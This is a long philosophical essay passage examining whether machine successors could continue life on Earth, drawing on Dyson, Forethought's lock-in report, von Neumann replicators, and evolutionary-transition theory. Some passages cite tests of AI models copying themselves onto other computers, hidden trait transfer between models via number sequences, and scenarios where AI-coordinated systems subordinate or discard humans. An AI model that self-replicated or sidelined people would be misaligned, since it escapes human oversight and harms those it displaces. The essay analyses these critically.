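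A shade also creates a new danger because it could fail, and somebody would have to maintain it for longer than animals have lived on land. Half a billion years from now, it would be holding back roughly 10 watts per square metre, nearly as much heating as three doublings of carbon dioxide would cause. If it failed then, organisms would get most of that warming within decades or centuries, instead of having had half a billion years to adapt to it.

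A long-lived human civilisation could build a shade without machine intelligence, or people and machines could build one together. The forests and animals underneath would benefit. This is the most literal way machines could keep life going, and it does not require them to succeed humanity.

Machines have a clearer advantage away from Earth. They need no air or food, and they can be built to withstand more acceleration and radiation than a human body can. At the speed of Voyager 1, the trip to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years. People would have to live and raise children on board for some 3,000 generations, whereas a machine could be switched off for most of the trip. Its parts would still have to work on arrival, and no computer has been in interstellar space for anywhere near that long.

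Organisms may also be able to leave Earth. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite work arguing that nothing in theory prevents photosynthetic life from adapting to space, and an experiment that grew a green alga under Mars-like air pressure, sheltered by common biological materials. They imagine plants spreading to high ground, then into the upper atmosphere and eventually to comets. They make clear that this is speculation, and the starship is speculative too.

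### Thinking for ever on a finite supply of energy

A successor that can move between stars could outlast the Sun. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether there is any limit to how long life can last. He could not say whether consciousness depends on particular molecules or only on how molecules are arranged. If it depends on particular molecules, life needs warmth and liquid water, and it ends when the free energy within reach runs out. Dyson, who called himself a philosophical optimist, assumed that only the arrangement matters. Life could then move into a computer or even a cloud of interstellar dust.

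He further assumed that a creature could be rebuilt to run colder. At half the temperature it would have the same experiences at half the speed. The power it needs is

*m* = *kfQT*²

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *f* is a fixed rate, *T* is the temperature and *Q* is the creature's complexity, roughly the number of bits it has to process per moment of awareness (about 10²³ for a person). Power falls with the square of the temperature because the creature does everything more slowly and each bit also costs less energy. At half the temperature it uses a quarter of the power, so each thought costs half as much.

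Below some temperature, a creature that thinks continuously can no longer cool itself, because the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the creature stops thinking for long stretches but keeps radiating heat. Suppose its temperature falls over time as *t*^−*p*, and the fraction of time it spends awake falls in the same proportion. Its total experience then grows as the integral of *t*^−2*p*, which has no limit if *p* is at most 1/2. The energy it uses grows as the integral of *t*^−3*p*, which stays finite if *p* is more than 1/3. A value of *p* between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore allows endless experience on finite energy. Dyson chose 3/8 and found that a society as complex as present-day humanity could go on forever on about the energy that the Sun radiates in eight hours. Life would become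 very slow, though, because the universe would grow sixteen times older each time the society's total experience doubled.

Two decades later astronomers found evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, worked out how this affects Dyson's plan. If the acceleration comes from a constant energy of empty space, then space has a minimum temperature, around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and nothing can run colder without using energy for refrigeration. Dyson's formula gives *E*/(*kQT*) moments of experience for an amount of energy *E* at temperature *T*. If *E* is finite and *T* can't go below a fixed value, the number of moments is finite too.

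Krauss and Starkman go further and argue that no expanding universe allows endless life. They calculate that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy. A sleeping society would also need an alarm clock, which would eventually break with nobody awake to mend it. Efficient computers would not solve the problem either. A computation can in principle give off almost no heat if it is slow enough, but erasing a memory always gives off some, and a mind with finite memory has to erase things to have new thoughts.

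*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson replied by proposing analog computers, which store information in continuous quantities, instead of digital ones, but that his scenario fails if the acceleration continues. He had already recognized in 1979 that the number of available atoms limits a digital memory, and had suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which astronomers could measure to more decimal places as the stars move apart.

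The limits that Krauss and Starkman find still allow more than 10⁵⁰ years, though they note that the death of stars or the decay of matter may become a problem sooner. Bach can accept a finite future, because he asks only that someone defeat entropy for as long as possible. If machines can do what these calculations require, they could last at least 10⁴⁰ times as long as Earth's plants. But Dyson assumes a body that works near absolute zero and never wears out, and he says he has no idea what would serve as its muscles or nerves.

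### Copying without drift

To last, a successor has to keep its design intact. Organisms do this surprisingly well. A child has about 70 new mutations among the 6.4 billion letters of DNA it inherits, or roughly one in 90 million. A typist that accurate would make one mistake in 180 long novels. Over a thousand generations, though, a line of descent collects tens of thousands of mutations. Selection removes many of the harmful ones and spreads a few useful ones, which is how lineages adapt.

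Digital copies can do much better, because a damaged copy can be checked against others. Suppose there are three copies of a file, and each has a probability of 0.01 of failing in a given year, independently of the others. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Even if someone repairs the copies every year, the vote will probably go wrong at least once within 10,000 years. With fifteen copies, repaired just as often, the chance of even one wrong vote in a billion years is about 0.06 per cent.

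The weak point is the assumption that the copies fail independently. If a shared flaw or a war had a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying all fifteen copies together, the file would last a million years on average, about as long as a mammal species. Making more copies in the same places would not extend that.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply this reasoning to goals as well as files in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Today's institutions change because leaders die, successors disagree and soldiers join revolts. Artificial minds need not age, and an institution could store whole minds and consult them about cases its founders never foresaw. If one site lost its data, other sites could restore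 it.

Learning is harder to control than damage, because an AI that acts in the world has to take in new facts, and these might shift its values even if every bit is stored correctly. Forethought's report proposes mostly administrative remedies. An institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for important decisions, have less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones, and reset any system that doesn't need a long memory. It could also keep its members away from arguments that might change their minds, which in the extreme would end progress in philosophy. According to the report, it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

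This is a claim about what is feasible, and the conditions are demanding. Somebody must first work out how to give AI systems the intended goals. The institution must also face no serious rival, or at least have the support of most of the world's economic and military powers. Error correction preserves the wording of a goal better than its meaning. If an instruction to protect life on Earth doesn't specify whether an uploaded forest counts, fifteen perfect copies will contain the same ambiguity. If the AI systems holding those copies all misinterpret the instruction in the same way, a vote among them will confirm the mistake.

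Digital copying is also hard to combine with Dyson's plan. The error-correcting methods Forethought describes need information in discrete units, but Dyson's endlessly growing memory needs continuous quantities. A successor might keep its goals exactly or add to its memories for ever, but it would have trouble doing both in the same memory. This conflict would take so long to arise that it doesn't matter for decisions about AI, except that it weakens claims that machines could be both immortal and unchanging.

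### Factories that build factories

All of this information has to be stored in something that wears out. If half the world's working servers failed every five years and nobody made new ones, fewer than one in a thousand would still be running after fifty years. To last, a machine population therefore has to make its own replacements and also replace the factories that make them.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that self-reproduction involves no logical paradox. A machine that contains a complete plan of itself might seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. His solution combines a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two in turn. When this machine is given a description of itself, the constructor follows the description to build a second machine, the copier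 duplicates the description without following it, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Cells turned out to use the same method, using DNA as instructions for building proteins and copying it when they divide.

Von Neumann's imagined robot, however, relied on a supply of ready-made parts. In the summer of 1980, a group of engineers meeting for NASA tried to do without one. They sketched a factory for the Moon that would arrive as a seed of about 100 tonnes, mine the soil, run on sunlight and build a copy of itself in about a year. The main difficulty was closure, their term for the share of its own needs that the factory could meet. Electronics and other precise parts were the hardest to make on the Moon, so the group allowed for some imports from Earth.

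NASA never built the self-replicating factory. Even if each factory needed only a small share of its parts from Earth, total imports would grow as the factories multiplied. If 5 per cent of each new 100-tonne factory came from Earth, the first copy would need 5 tonnes of imports. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, and the next doubling would need more than 5,000 tonnes. Until the factories could make all their own parts, their growth would depend on whoever made the rest.

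AI is much further from closure than that design was. Its chips come from a few enormous plants. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and it depends on specialists in lenses, lasers and much else. The plants need very pure water and chemicals, and steady power. People mine the ore, drive the lorries and mend the roads. A bacterium, by comparison, can copy itself from sugar and a few salts in well under an hour.

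A successor could use robots to run an industrial economy much like the present one, so it would not have to match the bacterium. Forethought assumes this when it supposes an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. If such systems existed, the industrial base would take a lot of work but would be possible in principle. A population that did not need to act quickly might also manage with simpler hardware that lasts longer. But the ability of future robots to run such an economy is still an assumption, and any claim that machines would outlast organisms depends on it.

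Evidence on how far AI systems can manage alone comes mostly from software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has examined whether they can carry out the steps a system might use to copy itself onto other computers. In its controlled tests, models improved quickly up to 2025 and completed many of the separate steps, but this did not amount to reliable self-replication in the real world. Newer models are likely to do better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in September 2026 that Claude was not fully autonomous on any part of the company's research that it had measured.

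Both findings concern a narrower skill than survival. A program that copies itself onto a rented server reproduces roughly as a virus does, using somebody else's machinery. It could spread to every data centre on Earth and still disappear a few decades after the last chip plant closed. Progress in AI research could bring the necessary robots closer, so the findings have some relevance, but neither is a test of closure.

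### The turnover of models

Bach says that species change will end once minds are software. Today's AI is software, and it turns over very quickly. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. If these models were species, their volatility would be far higher than any in the fossil record.

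These models aren't obviously species, though, and losing the lead isn't extinction. A model that has fallen to second place may still serve millions of users. Its developer may later withdraw it, but someone could run it again as long as a copy of the file exists, whereas no one can bring back trilobites. The count also combines models from rival companies. If two companies alternated in first place, the leading model would keep changing even if neither company ever withdrew a model.

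What the number means depends on what a model corresponds to in biology, and there are at least three candidates.

A model resembles a species in that it exists as many running copies with a common design, and developers often make a new model by modifying an old one. But the copies don't breed, and they don't normally pass on what they learn in use. Unlike most animals, a new model can also get some of its traits from an unrelated one, because developers can train it on the other model's answers.

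A single running copy looks more like an organism, since it takes in information, responds and eventually stops. But like its data centre, it can't repair itself. When it stops, nothing irreplaceable has to be lost except what it had stored about its current task.

The third comparison, with a body part, seems the best of the three for present systems. A stag sheds his antlers every year and grows new ones, usually larger while he is young. This is not a yearly extinction, because the stag is still there. Models are similarly replaceable parts of a larger system of companies and data centres that still includes human customers and engineers. On this view, a new leading model every seven weeks is a sign that the larger system is growing rapidly, but little evidence of how long it will last.

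Bach was speaking of a future mind that rewrites itself, whereas today's models mostly change when a company replaces them, so their turnover doesn't refute him. It does count against the idea that software is inherently stable. A program can be copied perfectly for a billion years, but people usually stop using it once something better comes along. Competition would give machines the same reason to replace one another, unless one of them could prevent it.

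### What an adaptable successor would have to keep

Bach expects software to escape turnover because he considers it infinitely adaptable. But a mind that keeps some part of itself fixed can only adapt so far, and one that keeps nothing fixed turns into something else.

If a machine intelligence rewrote a randomly chosen 1 per cent of itself each year, 37 per cent of the original would remain untouched after a century and 0.004 per cent after a thousand years. After a million years, the machine might resemble the original no more than a whale resembles its four-legged ancestor. That would be pseudoextinction, so the original machine would be temporary by the same rule that makes the human species temporary.

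Bach could reply that a mind that changed gradually might keep its memories and would never face an end, whereas every individual in between dies when one species evolves into another. That is a real difference, but such a mind has escaped only death, and Bach introduced machines as an escape from species change. The whale's ancestors also changed gradually, and they became a different kind of animal even though every generation could recognise its own young.

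Alternatively, the successor could protect a core, such as a goal or a set of memories, and change everything else. Forethought's report describes this kind of stability, which would end turnover in a meaningful sense. But the core would have to suit every situation that arises over millions of years, and the methods that correct everything else couldn't fix a mistake in it. If the makers leave a way to revise the core, somebody will probably use it eventually.

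The core that a machine successor preserves as it changes could be very small, perhaps no more than the goal to "keep going". Almost any change is compatible with that goal, so it would help the successor survive but do little to keep it the same. If there were many successors, those that spread fastest would become more common whatever their goals, so they would undergo selection and turnover much as organisms do. A single successor would avoid this competition, but it would have no relatives to carry on if it failed.

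A machine mind could also destroy itself by rewriting itself. If it changes itself once a day and one change in a million is fatal, it will last about 2,700 years on average. To match a mammal species that lasts a million years on average, it would need fewer than one fatal change in 365 million. Backups would help with mistakes that show up at once, since an older copy could take over. They would help less with a change that does its damage slowly, or one that makes the mind unwilling to restore the older copy.

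## On what grounds could a machine successor count as a continuation of life?

A machine could occupy the Earth for a billion years without continuing life, just as a well-maintained car park doesn't continue the orchard it replaced. Bach's argument therefore needs a reason to call a machine successor a continuation of life, but he assumes that it is one. Other writers appeal to what machines learn from people, to earlier mergers in the history of life, to definitions of life, or to a larger process that includes both life and machines, and each reason applies to a different set of machines.

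### Descent through culture

The idea that machines descend from people is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines". He asked what kind of creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the Earth, and answered that people were already making it. In his account, watches descended from the big clocks of earlier centuries, and some machines, like some animals, keep useless parts that reveal what they developed from.

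An obvious objection is that machines don't reproduce. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional author replies that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen. The example shows that machines could need help and still reproduce, but engineers contribute the whole design of a watch, while a bee contributes nothing to the design of a clover plant. Watches descended from clocks through what clockmakers knew and taught their apprentices, so their descent is a branch of human culture. Butler did not think this made machines welcome, and his letter ends, perhaps not quite seriously, with a call to destroy them all.

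Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw machines' descent from humanity as a reason for hope in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture has become increasingly important. Culture has so far depended on human brains, but machines as intelligent as people could sustain it and add to it by themselves, and genes would no longer play a part. Moravec thought of such machines as humanity's children, produced by human minds.

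Moravec took his precedent from Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, who had proposed that the first hereditary material was clay. Clay crystals grow in layers, and a new layer can copy the pattern of flaws in the layer beneath. Cairns-Smith supposed that some patterns helped crystals grow and spread, so that clay underwent a simple kind of natural selection. In his account, some crystals came to make organic molecules that were useful to them. Eventually some of those molecules could copy themselves better than the clay could, and they continued without it. He called this genetic takeover. In Moravec's version, genes correspond to the clay, and culture is the useful by-product that eventually continues without them.

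There is little direct evidence for clay genes. Many biologists accept a different takeover, in which RNA carried genetic information before DNA did. A cell can copy a sequence from RNA into DNA letter by letter, so the information can survive the change of material. A pattern of flaws in clay doesn't encode any protein, so if Cairns-Smith was right, the new genes took over the clay's role but none of its information. A machine successor might likewise take over humanity's role with or without keeping much of what humans know and care about.

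In *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), the computer scientist Leonard Adleman treats information as what evolves. He defines a "prene" as a basic unit of information that physical things can store. Genes are prenes found in DNA or RNA, memes are prenes found in brains, and "Turenes", named after Alan Turing, are prenes found in computers. A prene can move from one kind of host to another. No one has caught the deadlier form of smallpox naturally since 1975, but the virus's genome is now stored in computer files. Laboratory machines can make DNA from a typed sequence, so Adleman regards the computer as the virus's second host.

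In this sense, heredity can pass through a machine. But Adleman counts a prene as extinct only when no copy is left anywhere. By that standard, a hard drive on the Moon could keep the human genome from counting as extinct after the last person had died, and few people would find that reassuring. For anything to continue, something has to use the information.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn largely by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in vast amounts of human writing. They pick up grammar, recipes, proofs and prejudices from this text and use them to produce new text. In "Machine culture" (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued that intelligent machines now affect every part of cultural evolution. Machines produce new variants, such as game strategies, and pass culture on when people learn from chatbots. Recommendation systems influence which variants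 spread.

This is something like how people inherit culture. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, gives the example of hunting seals in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it is safe to eat, so young hunters copy their elders and perhaps make small improvements. A model trained on accounts of seal hunting gets some of the same knowledge from the same people. But it gets only what somebody wrote down, and it learns from millions of authors rather than a few elders.

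Heredity in a stricter sense may be easier to find between one model and another than between people and machines, where what is passed on looks more like schooling. In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers contained no reference to them. The effect generally failed unless both models had started as copies of the same model, so the trait passed between them by a route that depended on common ancestry.

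Patel's guest, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, accepted the example of the seal hunters but thought it mattered much less than Patel did. Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. He told Patel that language models only mimic people, and that even in humans imitation is a small addition to trial and error. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. The history of Go programs fits his view. AlphaGo began by studying games people had played, while AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself and became the stronger player. If the most capable future machines resemble AlphaZero, today's systems may be the ones that inherit the most from people, and their successors may be closer to the clay case.

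Even full inheritance might not count as continuation. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) discusses transmissible cancers in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. These cancers begin in one animal's cells and spread to other animals as living tumour cells. One such tumour has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years. Its cells descend from the first dog's by unbroken cell division, a closer tie than any machine could have with a person, yet nobody would say the tumour carries on what that dog was doing.

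Someone who believes in descent through culture can answer that the tumour kept the dog's genes but lost everything worth keeping about dogs, whereas machines would keep the best of what people have made. That may be right, but it depends on a judgement about which parts of an inheritance matter, and we can't derive that judgement from the fact of descent.

### A new major transition

In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit, or heredity takes a new form. The theoretical biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the idea well known with a 1995 book. They described three common features: units that could once reproduce alone can afterwards reproduce only as parts of the whole, the parts specialise in different tasks, and information is stored or passed on in a new way.

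The cells of animals and plants came about when one microbe began to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are mitochondria, which release energy from food and can no longer live on their own. If people and AI merged in a comparable way, the result would continue human life much as an animal cell continues the lineages of those two microbes.

Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that this could happen. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), a summary of their paper, says humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub. They see early signs in AI's existing influence on people's choice of partners, careers and education. People also train AI systems, which then affect how people behave, and anyone who leaves memory and decisions to AI may struggle without it. The AI would not have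 to copy itself at first. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of the paper, which describes a system spread throughout society that can't replicate but probably rewrites its own code in response to its surroundings.

Dependence alone isn't a major transition, though. City dwellers depend on sewers but haven't merged with them. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey says that combinations of humans and AI would also have to differ from one another, leave offspring that resemble them, and leave different numbers of offspring because of those differences. Current language models don't meet these conditions. They persist and change because their developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the human–AI combination has no offspring.

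Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes two ways humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. AI systems could reproduce and evolve as a separate lineage and then form a lasting partnership with humans, as two microbes did when they gave rise to complex cells. Or parents could pass AI on to their children, which Rainey argues would require only copying algorithms from the parents' devices to their children's.

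Suppose some families inherit an AI that is unusually good at noticing illness early, and these families raise 2.1 children for every 2 in other families. After ten generations, or nearly 300 years, the first group will have grown by about 63 per cent relative to the second. Natural selection would then act on families together with their AI, since neither the parents' genes nor the software alone would explain the difference.

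But software changes much faster than families do. The leading AI model has recently changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, roughly 200 models would lead the field between a mother's birth and her daughter's. If the manufacturer sends every household the same update, it also erases the inherited differences between families. Selection could act only if each family's AI kept a part of its own, such as its memories of the family, that children inherited and that affected how many children they raised. A government could require AIs to keep such a part, but a market that rewards the newest product would tend to prevent it.

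Businesses may be better candidates than families, because they already compete and can copy their methods quickly. They don't normally reproduce, but Rainey suggests that AI could change that. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy the system elsewhere, recruit staff and get a firm much like the first. Competition would favour the firms that made the most faithful copies. Those firms would probably select and train employees for their willingness to follow the system's instructions.

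Humans might not be in charge of the result. In the merger that produced complex cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created the AI would not protect them. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports his and Hochberg's suggestion that humans could become components of something that AI coordinates. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions. But people, unlike mitochondria, can mind losing their autonomy.

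All these versions require humans to remain as parts, and they may not always do so. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two competing powers, one of which spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. That power grows stronger, may take over the other, and might eventually dispense with its people altogether. A comparable loss has already occurred in a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, which has none of the mitochondria its ancestors had. The organism is still alive, but it doesn't continue the mitochondria. Similarly, a human–AI combination that shed its humans would no longer continue human life on this ground, whatever else it continued.

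Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, has a more hopeful view of such mergers. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, calls the arrival of AI a major transition in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's sense. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he believes that cooperation between different organisms is the main creative force in evolution, and that random mutation and natural selection are only part of the explanation. When two things that process information begin to cooperate, they can work in parallel and do more than either could alone. He regards human societies as an earlier example, because large groups of specialists can transplant an organ or go to the Moon, which no individual can do.

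If human societies are already larger units made up of people, AI may be joining an existing unit rather than creating a new one. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal issue, describes a proposal that closed human groups, each with its own culture, formed such units more than half a million years ago. On that view, AI resembles a new organ in an existing body, and a society could add it and remain the same unit.

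Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even if a human–AI combination had some properties of an evolutionary individual, it would need additional organisation to be a cognitive individual. A beehive, for example, can succeed or fail as a unit even if it has no single point of view. Bach hopes for a successor with awareness, so a merger that produced only a very successful unit of selection would not fulfil that hope.

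### Life defined by what it does

A machine with no human parts could still be alive. In the early 1990s a NASA committee adopted a working definition of life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The definition refers to a "system" because a mule can't have descendants and no single animal evolves, but both belong to a larger system that evolves. The definition doesn't mention cells, DNA or the Earth.

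Today's AI doesn't meet NASA's definition of life because it isn't self-sustaining. People supply its chips, power and repairs. A population of robots that mined, built and repaired everything it needed would come closer, but the word "chemical" in the definition might still exclude it because its designs would be stored in electronic memory. However, NASA wanted a definition to guide the search for life on other worlds rather than to classify robots. Someone who thinks that what a system does makes it alive has good reason to drop the word.

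The requirement of Darwinian evolution is harder to drop, and it excludes the machines that might last longest. If the error-correcting institutions in Forethought's report corrected every error, and their hardware never varied either, they would no longer be capable of Darwinian evolution and so would not be alive by NASA's definition.

Agüera y Arcas bases his account of life on function. In a talk transcribed in Reboil's *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he says that breaking a rock in half gives you two rocks, whereas a kidney broken in half no longer works. An artificial kidney made of carbon or tungsten would still be a kidney if it filtered the blood. Closer to Truth's *Agüera y Arcas's Computational Functionalism* quotes his full definition, in which life is a computational state of matter that modifies itself. It arises through evolutionary selection for the ability to persist "by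 actively constructing itself", which can mean growing, healing or reproducing.

He also pairs this definition with an experiment, in which his team filled 8,192 strings of computer memory, each 64 bytes long, with random values. Only eight of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in a very simple programming language, and the computer ignored the rest. The program repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them end to end, ran whatever instructions they contained and separated them again. At first almost nothing happened. After several million rounds, programs that nobody had written appeared and copied themselves over their neighbours, and one of them soon occupied about 5,000 of the strings.

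However, the team had chosen a language in which copying was possible, and the strings didn't have to find energy or repair the laptop. The result shows that selection can begin among random pieces of code, but not that code can sustain itself in the physical world. If descendants of such programs one day ran their own power stations, they would satisfy Agüera y Arcas's definition, and they would have inherited nothing from biology except the equipment on which they started. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Could computation connect origins life and intelligence* reports that he believes synthetic life is no different from natural life.

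Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness*, draws a wider boundary around everything that has a function, including people and existing technology. A cochlear implant, which sends sound signals to the nerve of a deaf person's ear, can't grow or reproduce by itself, but neither can a kidney. Both depend on a larger living system to make more of them. The astronomer Robert Jastrow called humans the reproductive organs of the computer. Agüera y Arcas replies that making computers requires other machines, and that today's large cities couldn't feed themselves without tractors and pumps.

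This counts machines as part of life, but through their present relations with people. If every person died, most of those machines would soon stop working, as a kidney does outside the body. A machine successor would have to become a complete living system, and the fact that implants are useful parts of the present one doesn't show that it could.

Sara Walker, a physicist at Arizona State University, includes technology for a different reason. In her view, some objects are so unlikely to form by chance that their existence is evidence of a long history of evolution and selection. She and the chemist Lee Cronin measure this with the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to make an object if you can reuse any part already made. The word ABRACADABRA has 11 letters, so joining them one at a time takes 10 steps. But you can build ABRA in three steps, extend it to ABRACAD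 in three more and then attach the ABRA you already have, for a total of seven. On this theory, an object with a high index that exists in many copies must come from a process that retains information about how to make it.

Language models have a long history of this kind. They run on chips, whose invention depended on physicists, who in turn depended on language, which emerged only after billions of years of cellular life. In "AI Is Life" (2023), Walker concludes that technology is part of life and not an artificial replacement for it. But she distinguishes being life from being alive. Life, for her, includes every object that only evolution and selection can produce, even a dead cat, while being alive means actively taking part in that process.

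Robert Hazen and colleagues disputed Walker's measure in 2024, arguing that certain minerals could contain structures with index values as high as those of large biological molecules. Even if the measure works, Walker's category is too broad to support Bach's argument. A nerve-gas factory is also the product of a long history of selection, so it would still be life in her sense if it poisoned everything on Earth and then ran automatically for a century. But it would be strange to describe that century as life continuing.

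Scientists don't agree that life needs a definition. Vidal (2009), in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*, reports a dispute between the ecologist Gerard Jagers op Akkerhuis and Rob Hengeveld. Jagers op Akkerhuis thinks a definition should depend more on how a thing is constructed than on whether it grows or reproduces, while Hengeveld considers such definitions scientifically worthless and possibly harmful. Some philosophers prefer to define life by self-production. People can therefore choose a definition that includes or excludes machines, depending on the conclusion they want.

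Agreeing on a definition of life wouldn't settle whether a machine successor continues it, because a definition classifies things one at a time and continuation is a relation between two things. The baby next door is human, but she doesn't continue your family. Similarly, a living machine could be a second instance of life that began after the first one ended.

### Membership of a larger process

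James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, looked for that missing relation in the history of the planet. The hypothesis holds that organisms and their surroundings together regulate the Earth and keep it fit for life. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from his book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock (2020) expected the next stage of that history to belong to intelligent beings that design and build themselves, starting from the AI systems people have already made. He called them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh. He thought they would be humanity's offspring and products of the same evolution.

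Lovelock gives two reasons to regard intelligent machines, which he calls cyborgs, as a continuation of life on Earth. Electronic life could not have arisen on a lifeless planet, because its components don't assemble themselves from rock and gas, so organic life has to bring it about. And at least at first, the cyborgs would need plants, animals and people to keep the Earth cool, which he expected to prevent a war between humans and machines. He also wrote that the new age would mark the end of nearly four billion years of biological life, after which the machines would have to do any cooling themselves.

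His first reason, if correct, ties every electronic being to some organic ancestor, but that ancestor could have lived on another planet. The second connects electronic beings to the Earth only for as long as they share an interest in its climate with organisms. Once they had the planet to themselves, they might want a different climate. Forests need water and animals need oxygen, but water and oxygen corrode metal, so machines could keep the Earth dry, cold and free of oxygen. They could kill everything that the old regulation kept alive and then regulate the planet more precisely than organisms ever have, so regulating it would not be enough to make them a continuation of life on Earth.

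Lovelock compares humans with the first photosynthesisers, which prepared the way for the next stage of evolution by filling the air with oxygen. But photosynthesisers survived alongside the animals they made possible, and animals still depend on them for food. The comparison therefore supports coexistence between humans and cyborgs better than it supports a world of cyborgs alone.

Sutton told Patel that the universe has passed through great stages, from dust to stars and their planets, then to life, and now to designed things. Organisms are replicators, so they can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence arises. In Sutton's account, designers do understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways. AIs might eventually design other AIs, and nothing would need to replicate any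 more. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development.

Current AI doesn't fit the last stage very well. Engineers design the learning procedure and choose the data, but training produces the billions of numbers that determine what a model does, and nobody fully understands the result. This makes training a model a little like having a child. Sutton prefers systems that learn from experience to systems into which people have put their knowledge. The systems he prefers would be even less like designs, unless people come to understand them better.

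The sequence also does not show that machines would continue life. Stars made beetles possible by making the elements in their bodies, yet hardly anyone thinks that a beetle continues a star. If designed machines follow life as life followed stars, they would be a product of life and could be as unlike it as a beetle is unlike a star. Sutton calls the change a transition away from replicators. But replication joins ancestors to descendants in a lineage, so the change he considers so important would also end the lineage.

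Writers also divide the past differently. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* describes an earlier scheme by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who counted six epochs, from physics and chemistry to the conquest of the universe, while Sutton has four stages. Someone with other interests could make flowering plants or the sense of sight the latest great step. The physical events are real, but which ones a writer puts in a single line depends on what that writer finds important.

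Sutton says it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by, though he finds it odd that people could choose something they feel so strongly about. If he is right, people may use the story of a larger process to decide that machines continue life, but the process itself doesn't show that they do. Patel answered that even accepting AIs as kin would settle little, since the Nazis were human too.

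### Machines that pass one test and fail another

A machine can count as a continuation of life on some of these grounds but not others. The table applies four of them to six cases. The third column uses NASA's definition of life without the word "chemical", to give machines the best chance of meeting it.

| Case | Inherits human culture | Has humans as parts | Meets NASA's definition without "chemical" | Belongs to Sutton's stage of designed things |
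|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's language models | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Families whose children inherit their parents' AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Self-sustaining, evolving robots trained on human writing, after human extinction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same robots, but trained only by their own experience | Hardly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robots trained on human writing whose design and goals never change | Yes | No | No | Yes |
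| Self-copying, evolving robots from another planet | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the inheriting families continue the human lineage, because only they still have human children. They also come closest to satisfying every ground. Bach's hope that humans will become part of something larger fits this case best, but it doesn't help justify a future in which humans have disappeared.

People who talk about a machine successor often seem to mean robots trained on human writing. Those robots would have a claim to be humanity's cultural heirs, and they could count as alive under a generous definition. These two claims are easy to confuse, and even together they don't show that the robots would continue four billion years of life on Earth. Reading Shakespeare connects the robots with a few thousand years of writing, and counting as alive puts them in the same category as other living things. Neither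 connects them with the forests and whales that make up most of what people mean by life on Earth.

The robots from another planet would be alive by the generous definition and would belong to the newest stage of Sutton's universe. They would still satisfy both standards if they landed tomorrow and sterilised the Earth, so meeting those standards is not enough to make a machine a continuation of life on Earth.

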